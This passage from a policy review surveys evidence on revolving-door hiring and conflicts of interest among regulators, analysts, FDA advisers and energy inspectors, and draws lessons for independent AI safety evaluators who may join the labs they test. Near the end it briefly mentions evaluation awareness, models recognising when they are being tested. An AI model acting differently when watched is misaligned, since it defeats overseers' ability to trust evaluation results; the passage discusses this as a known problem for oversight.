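deHaan and colleagues tested the theory on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the country's financial markets. They examined 284 civil cases over false accounts between 1990 and 2007, and traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers named in the court records. By 2011, 196 were still at the SEC, 37 had gone to other employers, and the remaining 103 had joined private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC.

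Because 93% of the cases settled, wins and losses were a poor measure of toughness. The study used three others: the money the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. In cases with monetary damages, lawyers who later joined law firms had obtained more than their colleagues. They were no different on the other two measures.

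The pattern was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that specialised in SEC work. For each additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), a later version of the paper, reached the same overall conclusion.

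Specialist firms may have hired the best lawyers, who would have been tough anyway. The results held after adjusting for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving the SEC, though such measures capture ability only roughly. If talent explains the results, they are still evidence against the idea that people who leave for law firms go easy on companies, but they no longer show that the hope of a job made anyone tougher.

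The study's biggest gap is that it covers only cases in which the SEC had already decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have helped get a case dropped earlier, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated but never charged. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which are harder to drop quietly, and found none. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) examines how the study measures job incentives and the quality of oversight.

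The SEC data also showed some favouritism. On certain measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. These firms may have been paying partly for contacts.

According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, SEC lawyers do not move to the leading firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, even though those firms do similar work and can be just as lucrative. If employers wanted only a record of tough enforcement, these firms should have been hiring SEC lawyers too. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

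### Rating analysts hired by investment banks

Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's who rated securitised debt, which is backed by pools of loans such as mortgages. Investment banks underwrite this debt (arrange its sale to investors) and often hire the analysts. A bank benefits from high ratings on its own deals, but it can also benefit from hiring an analyst who judges risk well.

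The banks more often hired the accurate analysts. Talent alone could explain that, so Kempf used two separate sources of variation in an analyst's chances of being hired by a bank. In both cases, accuracy improved as the chances rose. Kempf puts the improvement at 38–44% for a one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of being hired by an underwriting bank, according to her summary of the work, *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019).

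She also found evidence of favouritism, in line with Cornaggia and colleagues' results. So the prospect of a bank job seems to have made analysts more accurate overall without removing the temptation to help a particular bank.

### Banking supervisors

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US banking regulators. Because they could not tell who had made which decision, they compared the number of the most severe public orders each agency issued in each state and year with the numbers of staff who arrived and left.

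More regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency. However, this link was only about a sixth as strong as the link between enforcement and new arrivals. Lucca and colleagues think their results fit a "regulatory schooling" account, in which people join a regulator to learn the rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. This would still be a problem, because it would give regulators a reason to make rules more complicated than necessary.

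The evidence for either account is weak. During a crackdown, banks need more people who understand the rules, but they might still prefer to hire the most lenient of the available regulators, and agency totals wouldn't show that preference. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve to some extent" and say it can't rule out distortions in individual decisions.

### Why the results differ

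The studies partly measured different things. Cornaggia and colleagues, and Tabakovic and Wollmann, measured how people treated one future employer compared with everyone else. The SEC and banking studies measured how strict people were in general, which is like averaging all ten ratings in the invented example, so they could easily have missed favours to a single employer. Kempf's study and the patent study measured both, and each found signs of good work overall and of favouritism toward possible employers.

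Studies can also miss favouritism because of its timing. deHaan and colleagues describe an early version of the study by Cornaggia and colleagues, in which analysts who left for companies they had rated tended to be tough raters until their last year before leaving. A study that averaged their ratings over their whole careers would have found them strict.

The settings also differ in ways that probably matter.

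| People studied | Who hired them | How the employer was involved in their decisions | How outsiders could check the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating analysts (company debt) | The rated company | It was the company being judged | Other agencies' ratings, market prices and defaults |
| Rating analysts (securitised debt) | An underwriting bank | It sold the debt being rated | Later losses on the debt |
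| Patent examiners | A patent law firm | It filed the application | Slowly, through citations or lawsuits |
| SEC lawyers | A law firm, often a defence firm | Usually not involved | Court records |
| Banking supervisors | Banks and other private employers | Sometimes supervised by the same agency | Public orders, but not confidential ratings |

The most important difference seems to be whether the future employer gains from a lenient decision. A company gains directly from a better rating, and a patent law firm gains from a granted application. A defence firm usually loses nothing when an SEC lawyer is tough on another firm's client, and may see from the case that she would be a useful colleague. In this respect, an AI evaluator who joins the lab she tested is more like the rating analyst than the SEC lawyer.

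Outside checks may reduce favours without eliminating them. Anyone could compare analysts' ratings with another agency's, and analysts still inflated them, though only modestly. Patent examiners' decisions are much harder to check, and their leniency seems more substantial. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies use different scales and the jobs differ in many other ways.

Specialised skill distinguishes the two groups less clearly. Patent examiners and SEC lawyers both have detailed knowledge of one agency's procedures that employers value, but the main findings for the two groups are opposite. Skill did seem to matter within the SEC, where tougher enforcement was associated with jobs at the firms that could make most use of that skill.

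Results can conflict even within one profession. deHaan and colleagues review studies of companies that hired their former auditors. Several found that the quality of the companies' accounts stayed the same or improved, while others found that it declined. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argued that the revolving door can look more or less desirable in the research depending on the agency.

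### What the findings imply for cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period can stop people from taking a new job or, more mildly, restrict what they do in it, as the SEC's rules do. Former staff must stay out of matters they handled, and for two years they must notify the SEC when they represent someone before it on anything else. Senior officials may not appear before the SEC at all for a year. But when the former enforcement director Robert Khuzami joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could still advise colleagues and clients behind the scenes, according to *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the watchdog group POGO.

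These rules make it harder to exploit old contacts. They do less to discourage leniency before someone leaves, because the job is still available and well paid.

A ban on taking the job would target the incentive more directly. Patent examiners' leniency was about half as large in years of weak job growth, which suggests it would shrink if jobs were harder to get. But Kempf's results suggest that a ban would also make analysts less accurate, and she warns that restricting moves without changing analysts' pay could lower the quality of ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann also caution against reading their results as a case for a ban. Their data can't show whether less leniency would be worth the possible loss of talented recruits and examiners' effort.

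Recruitment is already a problem for some regulators. In the banking data, 88% of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. deHaan and colleagues expect that the SEC would have to pay more if it stopped its staff from moving to private jobs.

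A narrower rule would bar people only from joining organisations they had judged. Analysts could still build a reputation for accuracy and use it to get a job elsewhere. But people don't know in advance who will hire them. Patent examiners were lenient toward the firm that eventually hired them and also toward other firms in the same postcode, where the effect was more than half as large. To remove the incentive to be lenient, a rule would have to cover every firm an examiner might plausibly join, which is close to a ban on working as a patent practitioner.

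Another option is to recheck the work after someone leaves. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US rating agencies have had to disclose when an analyst joins an organisation she helped to rate, and to review the ratings she gave it. This lets the analyst take the job and may correct an inflated rating. The review depends on the agency's willingness to find fault with its own past work, and on records good enough for a second analyst to repeat the judgement.

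### Academic economists and disclosure

The evidence on academic economists concerns jobs and payments they already had. *Dangerous interconnectedness* (Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein, 2012) studied 19 prominent financial economists from two groups that proposed reforms after the 2008 crisis. Fifteen had worked with private financial institutions as board members, consultants or founders. The true number may be higher, because consulting work is hard to trace.

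Between 2005 and 2009, 13 of the 15 people with these ties never mentioned them in the academic papers that Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein reviewed. Eleven of them also wrote for the press, gave interviews or testified, and eight of those never mentioned their ties there either. The sample is small and deliberately limited to well-known people, but Reuters found something similar in 96 testimonies that 82 academics gave to two congressional committees between late 2008 and early 2010. In almost a third of them, the academics did not disclose their financial ties.

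It is much less clear whether the ties changed anyone's opinions. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein scored each economist's support for financial regulation on a scale up to 100%. Scores for individual proposals averaged about 11% for the 15 economists with ties and 12% for the four without. The joint proposals from the two groups these economists belonged to scored 28% and 32%. A group of more left-leaning economists scored 92%, but Epstein was a coordinator of that group and helped design the scale. The authors acknowledge that their sample is too small to separate the effect of financial interest from that of ideology.

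Public attention seems to have changed behaviour before any new rule did. The 2010 documentary *Inside Job* criticised economists' links to finance, and about 300 economists signed a letter asking the profession's main US association to consider a code of conduct. By early 2011, ten of the 19 had posted disclosure statements on their web pages. On average, they disclosed their ties in 28% of their new academic papers. Without one joint paper that described its authors' conflicts, the rate would have been 3%.

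The American Economic Association (2012) then tightened the disclosure rules for its journals. It had discussed the problem several times since the 1940s, but Bruegel's *Ethical economists* (2012) credits the film and the attacks that followed with making it act. From July 2012, authors had to name any interested party that had given them at least $10,000 over the previous three years, according to the UCLA Faculty Association's *Full Disclosure at AEA Begins Tomorrow*. The rules also cover payments to close relatives and partners, and authors must say if anyone else had the right to review the paper before they circulated it. Under the American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy*, a journal can withdraw its acceptance of a paper whose author hid a conflict, or publish a notice if the conflict emerges later.

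These penalties apply only to the association's own journals. According to Truth on the Market's *AEA Issues New Disclosure Guidelines for Economists* (2012), the association only "urges" economists to follow the same principles in newspaper articles, broadcasts and testimony to legislators. Economists are most likely to influence policy in these settings, where readers are least likely to look up a CV.

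Economists also have a reason not to disclose their conflicts of interest. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised survey of economists and the American public to measure how much credibility a paper loses when its authors have a conflict. An author who doesn't disclose a conflict avoids that loss unless somebody finds out.

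## Evidence from medicine and energy

Drug and energy companies hire people from the agencies that regulate them, and they also pay academics who stay at their universities. Medicine has good statistics on both, because the United States publishes many votes, payments and trial results. For energy, the best evidence comes from inquiries into particular failures. Evidence from these industries can suggest how lab hiring might affect AI safety research, but it doesn't measure that effect.

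### Cancer-drug reviewers who left the FDA

Medical reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judge whether a company's evidence justifies selling a new drug. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced the later careers of 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases. They took the names from the FDA's published reviews and searched staff records, LinkedIn, research papers and company websites, according to Mezher's *FDA and the Public Interest* (2016).

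By early 2016, 26 of the 55 had left the agency. The Hospitalist's *Analysis raises concerns about FDA reviewers* (2016) reports that 15 of them went on to work for or advise drug companies, two took other government jobs and one became an academic. Bien and Prasad could not trace the other eight, so at least 58% of those who left went to industry, and the share could be as high as 88%.

This study counts jobs and doesn't measure how anyone reviewed a drug. A reviewer who approved nine drugs out of ten and one who approved five out of ten would look the same in it if both later joined a company. Bien and Prasad could not compare approvals with refusals because the FDA keeps its refusal documents secret, as KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* explains. The patent study compared how examiners treated their future employers with how they treated everyone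 else, but Bien and Prasad had no equivalent comparison.

Most of the jobs open to departing reviewers may be in industry. Only one of the 18 whom Bien and Prasad could trace went to a university, so even perfectly fair reviewers might have ended up mostly at drug companies.

Prasad suspects that reviewers who hope to join a company give it the benefit of the doubt. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, told KFF Health News that so many people examine each major decision that it would be very difficult for one person to act improperly unnoticed. His argument is stronger for blatant favours than for small ones, such as accepting a weak comparison in a trial, and it depends on colleagues not all wanting the same jobs.

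A 2018 investigation in Science by the journalist Charles Piller came closer to the right comparison. Of 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left for new jobs, 11 worked for or advised companies they had recently regulated.

One case shows how hard such moves are to interpret. At a 2009 meeting on AstraZeneca's antipsychotic Seroquel, the FDA's director of psychiatric products defended the company's finding that the drug caused no extra sudden cardiac deaths. An academic objected that the company had pooled its trials incorrectly. In 2011 the FDA required a warning about the heart risk, and the director soon left to set up a consultancy that has helped AstraZeneca, among others. This looks bad, but he apparently broke no rules, and the FDA's outside advisers had also voted overwhelmingly for approval.

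### Payments to advisers after they voted

Those outside advisers, mostly academics, sit on panels that vote on whether the FDA should approve a drug. Piller examined what drug companies paid them afterwards. He searched federal payment records for 2013 to 2016 for 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014.

Forty of the 107 had received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the maker of a drug they had voted on or from its competitors. Twenty-six of those received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

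The totals need careful reading because they include research money that went to a university, such as most of the roughly $2 million that AstraZeneca linked to the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin. He said it paid for a large study at Duke University and that he did not benefit personally. The totals also include money from competitors, who might have preferred the adviser to vote against the drug. And companies want to hire leading cardiologists whether or not those cardiologists have advised the FDA.

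Piller did not test whether advisers who later received money voted differently from the others. The panel that included Halperin backed the drug seven to one, so his vote did not change the result.

The investigation did find a gap in the disclosure rules that matters for AI evaluators. The FDA told Science that advisers must disclose any "prospective employer" but not payments they expect to receive. An adviser would therefore have to disclose job discussions with a company but not an expectation that the company will offer consulting work. Halperin denied that such hopes had influenced him but agreed that they could influence others.

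### Whether advisers with company ties vote differently

In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) made the comparison that Piller could not, though for ties that advisers had already reported. She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011.

Advisers whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 49% higher odds of voting in its favour than advisers with no ties. Those who sat on advisory boards for that company alone had about five times the odds of advisers with no ties. If an adviser with no ties had a 60% chance of supporting a drug, the chance would be 69% for the first group and 88% for the second. Advisers with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not clearly differ from those with no ties.

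A company may invite people onto its boards because they already like its drug, which would explain part of the gap. The difference between advisers with one tie and those with several may arise because an adviser who works for many companies loses less by annoying one of them, and may also know more about how the drug compares with others.

Earlier studies had found no significant link between conflicts and votes. Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012), a blog post in favour of looser rules, cites a 2006 study by Lurie and colleagues and a 2007 follow-up that the FDA commissioned. In the 2006 study, excluding advisers with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug but would not have changed any majority. Both studies seem to have grouped together all advisers with a tie to the maker, so they could have missed an effect limited to advisers tied only to the maker.

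Lurie's data also ended in December 2004, just before a well-known exception. In early 2005 a panel considered three painkillers, including Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn over heart risks. The ten panel members with company ties voted nine to one both to let Vioxx return and to keep Bextra, a similar drug, on sale. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the panel would have rejected both drugs without those ten votes.

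A cancer specialist can work for dozens of companies, but an AI evaluator has only a handful of frontier labs. An evaluator with offers from several labs might resemble the advisers with ties to many companies, while one whose contract, former colleagues and career hopes all involve a single lab would be more like those who advised only the drug's maker.

### Who pays for a trial

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, studied funding rather than jobs. It combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

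Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

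The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and were better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. The difference must come from something those checks miss. Companies may sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work, but they can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products, or a different dose of the same drug.

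Something similar could easily happen in AI. An evaluator paid by a lab could follow every standard procedure and report the results honestly, but test the model only against weak attacks. A reader would have to ask who chose the test as well as whether the evaluator ran it properly. But Lundh and colleagues did not study what happens when an independent researcher takes a company job, so their result is more relevant to labs' grants and contracts than to labs' hiring.

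### What medicine did about it

Reforms in medicine included trial registration, public records of payments, and limits on who may advise the FDA. Each dealt with a different problem, and none stops a company from hiring its critics.

Before they know a trial's results, researchers can record what they plan to measure in a trial register. If they later drop a disappointing measure or never publish, outsiders can notice. The US government opened a public register in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered new trials. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post the results.

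Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed large heart-disease trials with US government funding. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration probably contributed to the drop by making it harder to search the data for a positive result to report. But better existing treatments could also have made new benefits harder to find, and companies were not the main funders of these trials.

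Compliance has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that had to post results under the 2007 law and found that 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had posted results at all. The FDA could fine offenders but had not yet fined anyone.

AI evaluators could register their tests in advance, and it would help if they tested a model on equal terms with its developer. But a lab can run a test privately in an afternoon and register it only if the model passes. Drug companies would find this much harder because a large trial takes years and involves hundreds of doctors and patients.

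The second remedy was a 2010 law that requires drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors, covering payments from August 2013. Piller's investigation relied on these records, so the law helps outsiders find conflicts. It is less clear whether it makes doctors less biased. Eleven of the 17 highest-paid advisers in his investigation had ties to competitors during or shortly before their FDA service, and five of the eleven also had ties to a drug's maker. The doctors had disclosed these ties in journals, but the FDA had not published any of them.

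Companies don't have to report the salaries of doctors they employ, so the records include a professor who takes $20,000 in consulting fees but not one who resigns to join the company. A similar register for AI would show which academics consult for labs but would omit the researchers whom labs hire.

The third remedy restricted who could sit on the panels. A 2007 law barred advisers with a financial interest in the outcome unless the FDA granted a waiver, and required the number of waivers to fall by 5% a year for five years, according to HBW Insight (2008). Drug companies warned that the FDA would lose essential experts. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reports that as many as 24% of panel seats were empty by the 2012 fiscal year, and Congress removed the limit on waivers.

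The limit was probably not the main cause of the empty seats, because many were still empty after it was removed. The FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* reports that 28% of seats were vacant in 2024, when the agency could grant as many waivers as it liked. It granted only 12. Of the 762 people it contacted about particular meetings, 49 did not take part because of a possible conflict and 264 did not for other reasons. Some experts with conflicts may never have applied, so the rules could still keep more people away than these figures suggest, but they don't seem to be the biggest obstacle.

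Fewer waivers don't necessarily mean fewer ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that 38% of panel meetings between 2013 and 2022 included at least one patient or consumer representative who was active in an advocacy group that took drug-company money. The FDA treats such a tie as an "appearance issue" and can authorise the representative to take part with a different kind of waiver, which it has never published.

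A panel without conflicts of interest also does little good if the agency doesn't consult it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA's requests for panel votes became less frequent between 2010 and 2021. When the FDA disagreed with a panel, it was usually more inclined than the panel to approve.

The FDA increasingly depends on industry money to pay its reviewers. Companies supplied 27% of the funding for its scientific reviews of drugs in 1993 and 75% in 2017, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Any leniency among reviewers could therefore come from the agency's dependence on these fees, which a ban on reviewers taking industry jobs later would not remove.

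### The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased US seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history.

The following month, the Interior Department's inspector general published a report on an MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Staff there had accepted hunting trips, meals and sports tickets from companies. One employee had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it. The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, was most concerned about how easily inspectors moved between government and industry, and noted that many of the people involved had known each other since childhood.

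The inspector had an obvious conflict of interest, but it did not cause the spill. A different office, in New Orleans, handled BP's well.

The national commission that investigated the disaster for President Obama gave much more weight to money and politics in its January 2011 report. The agency's budget had not kept up as drilling moved into deeper water, and it paid too little to attract experienced engineers. It raised billions of dollars a year for the Treasury, which gave politicians a reason to want more drilling. Oil companies had also resisted its attempts to make safety-management plans compulsory. A separate Interior Department review found that 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

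Shortly before the blowout, the crew misread a test of whether the well was sealed. The MMS had no rule that required this test or explained how to do it, so even an inspector with no interest in an industry job could not have enforced one.

Afterwards, the government moved royalties, leasing and safety into separate agencies. Inspectors had to stay away from a former employer's facilities for two years, and Congress allowed higher pay for engineers. These changes came close together, so it is hard to tell how much the restriction on inspectors achieved.

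### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which in 2012 called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could knock out the plant's electricity. The main regulator also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions to prepare.

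Senior Japanese officials often took jobs in the industries they had overseen, a custom known as *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"). In 2011 the economy ministry counted 68 former officials who had joined 12 power companies over the previous 50 years. That is little more than one a year, but they were senior, and younger officials might have wanted to follow them.

Movement within the government may have mattered more. The main nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and staff rotated between regulation and the ministry's other work. An official who forced TEPCO to build an expensive sea wall could soon be working for colleagues whose plans the wall had delayed. Rotation also gave officials little time to become experts, so they relied on what the power companies told them.

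The commission also described a motive unrelated to jobs. Regulators and power companies both feared that stricter rules would imply existing reactors were unsafe and lead to lawsuits that might shut the reactors down. A ban on regulators joining power companies would not have removed that fear. Japan responded in 2012 by creating a regulator outside the ministry and generally barring its staff from returning to departments that promote nuclear power.

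### The University of Texas study of shale gas

The Texas case involved an academic who kept his university post. In February 2012 the Energy Institute at the University of Texas at Austin published a study of hydraulic fracturing, which releases gas from shale by pumping fluid underground at high pressure. The study reported no evidence that fracturing itself had contaminated groundwater.

Charles Groat, a former head of the US Geological Survey, led the study. That July the Public Accountability Initiative, a watchdog group, revealed that he sat on the board of Plains Exploration & Production, a gas-drilling company that had paid him more than $400,000 in cash and shares in 2011. The study did not mention his ties to the company.

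The university asked a panel of three senior outsiders, led by the former aerospace executive Norman Augustine, to investigate. In December 2012 the panel criticised the failure to disclose the conflict of interest and found that the study's design, review and release fell short of scientific standards. The study's summary and publicity had played down the contributors' caveats and suggested that public fears had little scientific basis. The panel recommended withdrawing the papers so that their authors could finish them properly. Groat retired, and the institute's director resigned from that post.

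This was a failure of disclosure and review. A count of independent energy researchers would not have revealed it, because Groat was a professor throughout. Weak budgets and political pressure don't seem to explain it. The conflict of interest damaged confidence in the study but did not show that its main conclusion was false, since the panel did not establish that fracturing had contaminated any water.

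A watchdog group was able to expose Groat's tie because publicly traded US companies must disclose what they pay their directors. Private AI labs don't have to disclose what they pay professors who consult for them.

### How AI compares

| | Finance | Medicine | Energy | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of experts | Large | Large, but small in some specialties | Large, but small for nuclear power and deep-water wells | Small: about 1,100 people in the 2025 count |
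| Who holds the data | Companies, which publish audited accounts | Companies, which must give trial data to regulators | Operators, whose sites regulators can inspect | Labs |
| Whether outsiders can verify results | Often, from prices and defaults | Yes, but new trials are slow and expensive | Pollution can be measured; the risk of a rare accident is hard to check | Easily for released models; only with permission for internal ones |
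| Public funding of rival expertise | Central banks, regulators and universities | Tens of billions of dollars a year | National laboratories and geological surveys | Public institutes and grants, small beside the labs' spending |
| Legal power to compel access | Strong | Strong, because companies need approval to sell a drug | Strong on paper | Some in the EU; little in the United States |

AI's clearest advantage over medicine and energy is that outsiders can test a released model cheaply. If an evaluator reports that a public chatbot refuses dangerous requests, a student can try the same requests that evening. Nobody could recheck a heart drug or a reactor so quickly. A lenient evaluator therefore risks exposure, at least for claims about models that anyone can use. With open-weight models, outsiders can also run experiments on the model's internals.

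The advantage disappears for unreleased models and internal records. Even released models can recognise when they are being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness that drug trials don't have. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so a careful evaluation can be out of date soon after it appears, while evidence about a drug stays useful for decades.

AI is furthest behind in legal access. A drug company that refuses to give the FDA its trial data can't sell the drug, so the FDA can get the data no matter how many of its reviewers have left. Frontier models don't need approval from any US agency before release. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about the most capable models and access to test them, but the Commission will also need people who know what to ask for. The Minerals Management Service could inspect any rig in the Gulf, yet it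 lacked the engineers and rules to do it well.

Each departure is a greater loss in AI safety because the pool of experts is small, while in medicine there is often someone else available. Of the 107 advisers in Piller's study, 67 later received between $0 and $10,000 from the relevant companies. The ethicist Carl Elliott argues that many more experts would give up company money if the FDA made them choose. Halperin thinks getting expert advice may require accepting ties to companies. His view is harder to dismiss in AI safety, where a strict ban on past and future lab jobs could exclude a large share of the few people able to test a frontier model.

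Public money could slowly change that. Governments fund enough medical research that a scientist can spend a whole career studying drugs without working for a company that sells them. Few AI safety researchers can count on public funding to support a whole career outside the companies that build AI.
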